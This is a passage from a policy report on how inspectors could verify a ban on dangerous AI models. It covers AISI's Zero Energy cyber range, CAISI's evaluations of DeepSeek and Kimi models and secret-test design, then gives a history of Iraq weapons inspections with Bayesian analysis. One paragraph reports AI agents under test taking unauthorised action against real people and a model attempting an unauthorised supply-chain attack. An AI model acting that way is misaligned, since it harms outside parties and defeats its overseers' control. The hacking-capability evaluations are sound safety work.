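Epoch AI took two months to sort this out, using evidence from Anthropic, its competitors, its customers and a government. Inspectors in State B would have less evidence. They could avoid some of the confusion by naming the exact version they tested and reporting separately on each ability, with the number of attempts and the computing budget. People who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether State B's model was "a dangerous hacker".

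### A network with no planted way in

AISI now has a test that addresses several of these problems. The institute used to rely on public hacking puzzles, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore started building its own simulated networks.

AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route deliberately built in for the attacker. Corporate, management and research computers are in separate zones, and security software monitors the machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details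 for it. The model had to gain administrator control of the research zone, and AISI gave it no further guidance (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research zone in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Luck is unlikely to explain its 12 successes, because a model with a true success rate below 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

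The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, nobody responded to alarms, and the software lacked the latest security updates. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks. AISI showed that the models could take over this network under these conditions. If the disputed model were B's, B's experts would probably challenge the result by citing the router mistake first.

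Because AISI disclosed the mistake, other experts can judge how much it matters, and AISI could correct it and run the test again. An inspectorate would lose far more credibility if it hid such a mistake and a rival discovered it.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence, because it might succeed with more help. Zorz reports AISI's view that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guide could all improve a model's results. An inspectorate could truthfully report that B's model failed under stated conditions, but A could always ask for another attempt under better ones. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks hacking abilities. Such an argument would need evidence that the testers had tried hard enough, and A and B would have to agree in advance on what counts as enough.

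AISI said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI wrote that threshold, and other testers draw the lines elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones, 39 percent of hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI model. GPT-6 Astra would have been banned under a treaty that prohibited models able to take over Zero Energy, but not under one that prohibited only models able to solve Irregular's elite challenges.

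Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and by December two models had beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The treaty's tests would therefore need revising as often as its inspection procedures.

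The test itself could be quick. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and a challenge inspection like those for chemical weapons would last up to 84 hours. Inspectors who brought a finished test network might therefore get an answer in one visit, if B let them run its model. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release and with the safeguards off.

### When a rival's laboratory is the judge

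The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models without needing their makers' cooperation, because the makers had published the weights. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI reproduced a score DeepSeek had reported.

CAISI used nine tests in five fields. Some of its results were:

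| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |

To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model solves a task is:

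1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores AI models on a scale where every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek reported results about as good as those of models released only two months earlier. The two accounts are compatible because they rest on different tests. In software engineering, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 points behind on CAISI's private one. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests or reported the tests on which it did best, or the private test may measure something else.

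The length of the lag also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, so giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag. AISI, which looked only at hacking, put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. CAISI also notes that its scores on the public software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, supporting software and computing budget. That is a reason for caution about its absolute scores, although it used the same budgets for every model.

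China's more obvious objection is that CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, covered three Chinese and four American models on 19 tests. When it was published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The announcement reported how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives but gave no matching figure for misleading American narratives.

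CAISI's technical work looks fairer than this language. It chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. It also published favorable findings that a laboratory that only wanted to belittle Chinese AI could have left out. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests. It also called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release.

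Even honest experts can work for an office that decides which models to test and which reports to publish. CAISI and AISI published a joint report only a month after the reported pause in CAISI's publications, but a government that can delay inconvenient reports could also have timed this one to suit itself.

CAISI's record on Chinese models would not tell State B much about how an American laboratory would behave in a dispute over a ban. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and so has a reason to rate Chinese models low, but a government that accuses a rival of building a dangerous model has a reason to rate that model high. If CAISI had to decide whether a Chinese model violated the ban, outsiders could not easily tell which interest was stronger.

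Bringing in a second government helps only if it is independent of the first. In July 2026, the American institute CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that it trailed the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. In another test, on 41 real flaws, it produced no complete exploits, while the leading American models produced 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Britain's involvement might reassure France or Japan, but China would point out that Britain is an American ally.

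The single success on The Last Ones also shows why inspectors need many attempts before concluding that a model cannot do a task. With slightly worse luck, the two governments would have reported that Kimi K3 could not finish the network at all. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, and inspectors would need 29 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

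### Published weights and hidden models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to trust one laboratory. Researchers in India or Brazil can download the same files as CAISI, confirm that they match and repeat the public tests. If they get the same scores, China can no longer blame American bias for them, and if they don't, both sides have to explain the difference. Repeating tests is also fairly cheap. A dozen runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, though the laboratory would need a copy of the network.

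Anyone can further train a model whose weights are published, perhaps giving it abilities that it lacked during the test. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. A finding that a model lacks dangerous abilities therefore covers only the published files. The treaty would have to specify whether a model is legal if a week of extra training would make it dangerous.

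A's accusation is about a model that B has not published and denies having. Public tests of B's other models set only a lower limit on what B's developers can do, because the developers may have better models they haven't released. CAISI's figure of an eight-month lag covers only public models. Even if B's best public model were eight months behind the best American one, B's army might have a newer model. A's laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models doesn't show which state is ahead.

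B might agree to a test that keeps the weights secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one that uses security features in recent AI chips. B supplies the model, the inspectors supply the test questions, and both sides review the code that runs the questions on the model. Each side learns only the final result. But the board warns that a state using all its means could probably break this confidentiality. The Oxford Martin School's shared data centre would add physical protection. Neither arrangement would help if B denied that the model existed.

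The inspectors would also have to keep a dangerous model under control while they tested it. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain, and tightened its security. If an inspectorate had such an accident with B's model, B and other members would have good reason to refuse further tests.

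### Secret tests and open ones

B can easily prepare for a test it knows in advance. Models learn from public text, so published questions and answers can end up in their training data even if nobody intends to cheat. CAISI and AISI therefore keep some of their tests private. An inspectorate would have another reason to keep tests on hacking or biological weapons secret, because a detailed test could give attackers useful information.

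But if the test is secret, other governments can't repeat it or check that it was fair. B could say that A's experts had written it to produce a guilty verdict, and the inspectors could not rebut this without revealing the questions. The Oxford Martin School recommends transparent infrastructure with secret test content. B could then inspect the computers and the scoring rules but not the tasks, so it would still have to trust whoever wrote them.

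An inspectorate could reduce the conflict by revealing some of the tasks after the test. It might write 200 tasks, choose 100 at random for the test, and publish a fingerprint of all 200 beforehand so that anyone could later confirm that no task had changed. After the test, it could publish the harmless tasks among the 100. Other laboratories could then check the scoring, and repeat those tasks if they had the model.

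The remaining 100 tasks could show whether B had prepared its next model for the published ones. If that model solved about half the tasks in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points. The comparison would work only if the inspectorate dropped few tasks for secrecy, because removing the dangerous ones from one group would make the two groups different.

A and B could also each write half of a secret test. If B's model crossed the threshold on both halves, B would have to explain why its own tasks gave the same result as A's. If the model crossed it only on A's half, the inspectors would have to decide whether A's tasks were unfair or B's were useless. They would need enough expertise of their own to judge the tasks, which is harder than marking the answers.

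Governments have made a modest start on common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out best practice. NIST lists a publication by the network that sets out key practices and open questions. China was not among the network's founding members, so agreement within it would not mean that the two main rivals agreed. The exchange of testing methods that Washington and Beijing are planning could matter more, especially if each side ran the other's tests on a public model and they compared scores before a dispute arose.

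## Iraq: inspectors against intelligence, 1991 to 2004

In early 2003 American and British intelligence agencies were convinced that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the US government also accused it of rebuilding its nuclear programme. International inspectors searched the country for almost four months and could confirm neither charge. After the United States and Britain invaded, their own experts spent more than a year searching sites, interviewing scientists and examining archives. That search makes it possible to say who was right, which is rare in disputes of this kind.

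### How UNSCOM exposed a hidden programme

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy any record and take samples out of the country. The Council barred other states from buying Iraqi oil until Iraq complied.

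Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA in 1991, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that people had expected the sanctions to make Iraq declare its weapons programmes quickly and completely. Instead, Iraq denied having a biological programme and at first denied having a nuclear one. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of the weapons it hadn't declared. Destroying them without inspectors present was itself a violation, and it left Iraq with little proof that the weapons were gone.

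The inspectors checked Iraq's declarations by drawing up a material balance: they took what Iraq had made or bought, subtracted what it said it had destroyed or used in its war with Iran, and asked where the rest was. This method exposed the biological programme. In 1988 Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, but its hospitals needed only about 200 kilograms a year. In 1995 UNSCOM showed Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who ran the programme, papers about purchases from a British supplier. Taha admitted that Iraq had produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin. The papers reportedly came from Israel, one of Iraq's enemies, but UNSCOM could check such information with the exporters.

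In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to a chicken farm full of documents. The documents also revealed that in 1990 and 1991 Iraq had hurriedly tried, without the agency's knowledge, to build a nuclear weapon from material under IAEA safeguards. Blix later said, in the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that Kamel's papers were valuable history but did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon.

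Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. In August 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as a reminder that defectors had often revealed more than inspections had. He did not mention Kamel's statement about the weapons, and the interview notes became public only a few weeks before the war.

UNSCOM had been right about the biological programme when Iraq denied it, although it took four years to establish this. Its later searches found much less. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, pointed out that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, and that this work was largely over by 1994. After that, UNSCOM mostly destroyed equipment and buildings. It couldn't tell whether Iraq had no weapons left or was hiding them well.

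### How spying ruined UNSCOM

UNSCOM had no satellites or informants of its own, so it relied on governments for help. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it, and some UNSCOM inspectors came from national intelligence services. According to Blix, teams of 50 to nearly 100 people travelled to Iraq through Bahrain, where they were briefed and later debriefed at an American base.

When Iraq hid documents and equipment, UNSCOM started investigating the organisations responsible. These were largely the same security services that protected Saddam from coups and assassins. Anyone who learned how these services moved files around the country would also learn something about how they protected him.

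In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy for its own purposes. *The Washington Post* wrote that CIA engineers working as UN technicians had installed equipment to spy on Iraqi sites without the knowledge of Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head. Butler denied that foreign agencies had exploited UNSCOM this way. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and it could now cite American press reports to support the accusation. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that the affair discredited the whole of UNSCOM and was one reason the Security Council replaced it.

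In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully with UNSCOM, and withdrew its inspectors just before the United States and Britain began several days of bombing. The IAEA reported at the same time that Iraq had given it the cooperation it needed, and Russia accused Butler of distorting the facts. Iraq didn't let the Council's inspectors back in for almost four years. During that time, American and British analysts had to rely heavily on defectors, satellite pictures and UNSCOM's old files.

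### A new inspectorate under UN contracts

In December 1999 the Council set up the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC, and Blix became its head. France, Russia and China abstained from the vote. UNMOVIC's staff worked under UN contracts and answered to the UN, not to their own governments. They travelled through Cyprus instead of the American base in Bahrain. They welcomed intelligence from governments but were not supposed to supply any in return, although Blix conceded that they probably told a government whether its tip had led to anything.

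By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, including 84 inspectors, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). About a dozen governments had given it information. Its mix of nationalities helped end a dispute over surveillance flights. Iraq objected to American U-2 planes but accepted them after Blix proposed adding French and Russian aircraft and German drones. Blix thought Iraq found an international operation less humiliating than an American one.

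Blix also wanted inspections to be less confrontational. He thought UNSCOM had behaved too much like Rambo, and that some of Iraq's resistance had been a reaction to this. UNSCOM's staff had regarded the IAEA's inspectors as diplomats in striped trousers.

Despite UNMOVIC's better rules, Iraq kept the inspectors out until September 2002. It agreed to inspections as American forces were gathering for a possible invasion, and Blix considered that build-up the main reason. In November the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which strengthened the inspectors' powers and gave Iraq a last chance to comply. Inspections began on 27 November.

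### Almost a thousand inspections

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited, before it withdrew on 18 March 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) cites these figures from UNMOVIC's report to the Council. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) lists another 237 inspections at 148 locations, 27 of them new.

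Iraq gave UNMOVIC far better access than it had given UNSCOM. UNMOVIC reported that its inspections were unannounced, that Iraq almost always let its teams in promptly, and that they saw no convincing evidence that anyone had known they were coming. The teams took more than 300 chemical and biological samples. By the end of February they had screened three quarters of them, and the results were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

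The clearest violation was the Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests when the limit was 150. On 10 and 11 February UNMOVIC consulted experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States. It concluded that every version of the missile could exceed the limit, and on 21 February it ordered Iraq to destroy them. Iraq had destroyed 72 by the time the inspectors left. The great powers disagreed bitterly about Iraq, but this question was easy to settle because the limit was a number and Iraq itself had declared the test results.

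The inspectors' other finds were minor. They included 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, 231 illegally imported missile engines, and at most a litre of a chemical used to make mustard gas. The inspectors also found some support for Iraq's claim that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. Excavations by UNSCOM and UNMOVIC accounted for 128 of them, and liquid from two tested positive for anthrax. The inspectors could not tell from the fragments how much anthrax Iraq had made, or what had happened to the other 29 bombs.

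Interviews were less productive. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and got 14. The scientists often wanted an official present, or a tape recorder running, so they could prove they had said nothing wrong. The American and British governments pressed Blix to take scientists and their families abroad. He doubted this would help, because Saddam could still take revenge on relatives who stayed behind.

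The inspectors also tested the intelligence agencies' claims. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that governments gave UNMOVIC about 100 tips about where to look, and that it had time to visit about 30 of the sites. None had weapons of mass destruction, but three produced something else. An IAEA article lists these finds as nuclear documents, missile parts and empty warheads, although Blix told the inquiry that the inspectors had found the warheads on their own. British witnesses at the inquiry spoke proudly of four hits in ten tips, and Blix replied that they should ask what the hits were.

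If even one tip in ten had pointed to real weapons, and the inspectors would have recognised them, 30 visits would have had about a 96 percent chance of finding some. The empty visits therefore showed that the agencies didn't know where any weapons were, but were weaker evidence that none existed. Blix thought the agencies should have started to doubt their sources, and he began to doubt them himself in January 2003. According to Dawn, he later remarked that it was strange to be certain that weapons existed without knowing where any were.

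### The aluminium tubes and the forged letters

One of the two central pieces of evidence in the American nuclear case against Iraq was its attempt to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Washington said the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reports that President Bush had made the centrifuge claim in two major speeches.

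The IAEA investigated whether Iraq was making the rockets and whether it had the other things a centrifuge programme needs. It inspected factories, studied designs and purchasing records, and questioned the engineers. A team of customs investigators and computer specialists copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and state factories. The agency found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. It also established that none of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge, and that fewer than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked at the company that succeeded it. Blix thought nuclear programmes were the easiest kind to inspect because inspectors who find one part know which others to look for.

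Even within the American government, centrifuge experts at the Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for enrichment, but the intelligence agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 included their view only as a dissent.

The other piece of evidence was a set of documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The United States gave them to the IAEA in February 2003 and expressed some concern about whether they were genuine. By Blix's account, the agency recognised them as forgeries in less than a day. Outside experts agreed, and the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported the finding to the Security Council on 7 March. Four days later the CIA accepted the inspectors' conclusion in an internal memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), but this made no difference to the war, which began the following week.

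The IAEA noted that showing the documents were forged did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence and had not seen the forgeries when it made its assessment. Inspectors often face this difficulty when they rebut an accusation, because they can discredit the evidence they receive but the accuser can say that it has more.

By 17 March, the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The agency estimated that it needed another two to three months to give the Council credible assurance of this, if Iraq kept cooperating. It said some uncertainty would remain, which it planned to address by keeping permanent monitors in Iraq.

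### What the occupiers found

After the invasion, the United States formed the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people under CIA direction, to search for the weapons. David Kay, its first leader, resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that almost everyone had been wrong. His successor, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, published the main report that autumn.

| Subject | American and British claims before the war | Inspectors by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group in 2004 |
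|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Washington said Iraq was rebuilding its programme | No sign of a revival | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq had stocks, which Washington put at 100 to 500 tonnes | Empty warheads, a few old shells, and large amounts unaccounted for | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile laboratories | No weapons or mobile laboratories found, but anthrax unaccounted for | Iraq appeared to have destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 |
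| Missiles | Iraq was breaking the range limit | The Al Samoud 2 broke it | Iraq was also planning missiles with much longer ranges |

The intelligence agencies were right about missiles but wrong about nearly every other important question. The Survey Group found that Saddam hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended, which had been a real concern. It found no stockpiles, and that result was especially convincing because the government that sent the group badly wanted to find them.

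The inspectors did not predict this result. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that in the autumn of 2002 he privately believed Iraq still had such weapons. He especially suspected anthrax, and one of his inspectors showed him evidence that he found very convincing. But part of it depended on a CIA document that the agency would not let him see, so he refused to say that the anthrax existed. UNMOVIC was more reliable than the intelligence agencies because it didn't report its chairman's suspicions as findings.

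The British government's dossier of September 2002 was less careful. As Blix noted, much of it drew on UNSCOM's accounts, but it said that Iraq had items UNSCOM had listed only as unresolved. When Blix read the dossier, he found it plausible and assumed, or at least hoped, that the British had further evidence.

UNMOVIC's caution also protected it from the opposite mistake of declaring Iraq free of chemical weapons. If Blix had certified this in March 2003, he would have been wrong, because American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions there between 2004 and 2011. These were left over from the 1980s programme and were not the active arsenal that Washington had described.

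### Why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty

Saddam obstructed inspectors for years even though he had little to hide. For a long time the main explanation was that he wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still have weapons. This resembles Baliga and Sjöström's model of strategic ambiguity. This motive probably explains some of his behaviour, but Iraq was also telling the world that it had disarmed. And according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam assumed that the United States must know he had no weapons. If so, he could hardly have expected to bluff Washington.

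Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared inspections would help his enemies overthrow him. Their explanation fits the records captured after the invasion better, at least for the late 1990s. UNSCOM's searches for hidden files took inspectors into the offices of his bodyguards and secret police, and the CIA was supporting plots against him at the time. By early 1998 Iraq also knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. When Iraqi guards delayed inspectors at a gate, UNSCOM suspected that they were hiding weapons, but they may have been protecting information about Saddam's security. The United States made this obstruction more likely by using UNSCOM to spy, and then treated the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

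Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's earlier lies also left its leaders struggling over how much to reveal. Admitting more would confirm that they had been lying and make an end to sanctions less likely, but denying everything would also keep the sanctions in place. The United States made this worse by suggesting in the 1990s that it would keep sanctions while Saddam ruled, whatever the inspectors found. Blix recalled that Britain also seemed to want to close the nuclear file in the late 1990s, but that Washington refused.

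Saddam's officials did not always obey him. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, they kept acting as though they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. An official who had spent four years deceiving inspectors on Saddam's orders might reasonably have wondered whether the new order was sincere. Blix suspected that pride played a part too. He remembered Iraqis arguing over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty.

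Obstruction is still some evidence of guilt, because a state with hidden weapons has more reason to obstruct than a state without them. But the state may be protecting something else, and outsiders may not learn what it was until they read the state's archives.

### What the burden of proof did

Iraqi officials told Blix that a suspect is innocent until proved guilty. He answered that this rule did not suit a state known to have had the weapons, and that his inspectors would assume neither guilt nor innocence. In practice the burden of proof fell on Iraq, because the Council would not lift the sanctions unless Iraq handed over any weapons or showed convincingly what had happened to them.

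Iraq had made this task very hard for itself by destroying weapons in secret. Its declaration of December 2002 ran to more than 12,000 pages, but UNMOVIC found little new evidence in it about the old weapons programmes. Blix was disappointed at the time, but later acknowledged that Iraq could hardly have declared weapons it didn't have.

The material balance made matters worse because it depended on good records. If a country had produced 3,000 tonnes of chemical agent and reported using 2,500 tonnes in a war, an error of 10 percent in the second figure would leave 250 tonnes unexplained, even if the country had nothing left. Blix had thought the Iraqis were excellent bookkeepers, so he grew suspicious when their numbers didn't add up. He later concluded that they had kept worse records than he had thought, particularly during the rush to bury things at the end of the Gulf War.

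In early 2003 Iraq offered to dig up the places where it had destroyed its weapons and measure what remained in the soil. Blix wondered whether this could prove how much had been destroyed, and compared it to proving the volume of milk poured out ten years earlier. His scientists were more hopeful, but they had to leave before they could finish.

The burden of proof also shaped how governments read the inspectors' reports. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Nine days later, US Secretary of State Colin Powell quoted this remark to the Council to support the American case. In a reply published by ReliefWeb, Iraq complained that Powell had taken the remark out of context and ignored what Blix had said about Iraqi cooperation. Blix later explained that he had been harsh partly to frighten Iraq into cooperating.

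In March, UNMOVIC completed a long list of unresolved questions. Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, saw it as proof that Iraq was still obstructing inspectors, but Blix said it mainly described the 1990s.

### Twenty empty visits

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, helps to explain why fruitless inspections changed so few minds. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. Inspectors make 20 visits and find nothing. If weapons exist, each visit has a chance d of exposing them, and the visits are independent of each other. The government should then believe in the weapons with a probability of:

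0.9 × (1 − d)^20 / [0.9 × (1 − d)^20 + 0.1]

| Chance that one visit would expose the weapons | Belief after 20 empty visits |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 52 percent |
| 5 percent | 76 percent |
| 2 percent | 86 percent |

Two governments can therefore start with the same belief, see the same results from 20 visits and reason correctly, yet reach different conclusions because they disagree about how good the inspectors are. One now thinks the weapons probably don't exist, while the other has hardly changed its mind.

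The empty visits can also damage the inspectors' reputation. Suppose the government is 90 percent sure that the weapons exist but doesn't know how good the inspectors are. It considers them equally likely to be good, with a 20 percent chance per visit of finding the weapons if they exist, or poor, with a 2 percent chance. After 20 empty visits, it is still 75 percent sure that the weapons exist, but its belief that the inspectors are good has fallen from 50 to 14 percent. Because it was so sure of the weapons at the start, it mostly concludes that the inspectors missed them.

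Officials in Washington and London had some reason to think this way. Before 1991 the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a huge secret programme elsewhere. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, cited this failure when it warned that imperfect inspections could create a false sense of security. But by 2003 the inspectors had the right to visit undeclared sites, so the earlier failure was a poor guide to what they could do.

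The Iraq Inquiry found the same reasoning in the British government. On 17 February 2003 Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, advised that inspections might well produce no conclusive evidence, because Saddam had many ways to thwart them. Three days later his office called the chances of success slim. That month Blix suggested to Prime Minister Tony Blair that Iraq might not have many weapons of mass destruction after all, and Blair replied that the intelligence was clear. If the agencies expected inspectors to find nothing whether or not Iraq had these weapons, then finding nothing would be only weak evidence that it had none.

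More visits would help only up to a point. To lower belief in the weapons as much as 20 empty visits would with a 20 percent chance of finding them each time, inspectors with a 2 percent chance would need about 220. They made more than four times that many. But many of their visits were to the same sites, and a sceptic could say that the weapons were in an underground store the inspectors hadn't been told about, where they had no chance of finding them. Blix admitted that he couldn't search every cave in Iraq.

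Inspectors could therefore persuade more people by letting states test their methods before a dispute. State A could hide undeclared chips in one of its own data centres and see whether the inspectorate found them. If State B did the same, both would have evidence about the inspectors' detection rate that did not depend on what either believed about the other. The inspectorate would have to pass these tests, which is far from certain.

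### Whether any finding could have stopped the war

Bayes' rule matters only if the accuser's decision depends on its beliefs. A common objection to drawing lessons from Iraq is that Washington had decided on war regardless of what the inspectors found. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration mainly feared that Iraq's weapons might threaten the United States, especially through terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance.

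If the hegemony school is right, Iraq is weak evidence about whether a great power can trust inspectors, because Washington's decision didn't depend on what they found. A more convincing inspection might have prevented the war if the security school is right. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, which takes the security view, Washington's main motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. But the nuclear evidence was collapsing in the two weeks before the invasion, which is a difficulty for that view.

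The timing supports the claim that the decision came first. American forces were gathering before the inspectors arrived, and the invasion started while the IAEA was asking for two or three more months. Blix found it curious that the British and American governments declared the inspections useless just when Iraq was becoming more cooperative. But a government that believed Iraq had the weapons and distrusted the inspectors might have acted much the same. It would also have worried that its troops couldn't wait indefinitely and that Iraq would stop cooperating if the troops left.

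The inspectors had more influence on other governments. The United States and Britain sought the Council's approval for war but could not win a majority, and France, Russia and China were opposed. The governments that opposed the war did not necessarily believe that Iraq had no banned weapons. CBS News reported Blix as saying that all the Western agencies he had met were fairly convinced the weapons existed, while Russia had never affirmed that they did. Some governments also had commercial or political reasons to oppose the war. Still, the inspectors' reports made it easier for opponents to argue that inspections were working and should continue. The Council's refusal did not prevent the war, but it left Washington and London with less legitimacy and fewer allies.

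### Where Iraq differs from a dispute over AI

In 2002, Iraq was weak and under sanctions, and an invasion force was assembling nearby. UNMOVIC's excellent access depended on that threat. Nobody could put comparable pressure on State B if it were a great power with nuclear weapons. Iraq therefore shows what inspectors can do with full access, but not how they would get that access from such a state.

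Purchases of materials were also stronger evidence in Iraq than they would be in B. Hospital use could explain only about half a percent of the growth medium that Iraq imported in 1988. B's commercial AI industry could plausibly explain every chip B bought, so a large purchase would not be suspicious in itself.

The IAEA's experience with HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used in nuclear weapons, is a closer parallel. The agency had 228 tonnes of it under seal when it left Iraq in 1998. When it returned, it learned that Iraq had moved 32 tonnes, supposedly for civilian use. Inspectors checked the paperwork and found traces of HMX at the sites Iraq named, but the agency had no technical way to verify how much Iraq had used in the explosions it declared. Computing time is just as hard to trace afterwards unless someone metered it while the chips were running.

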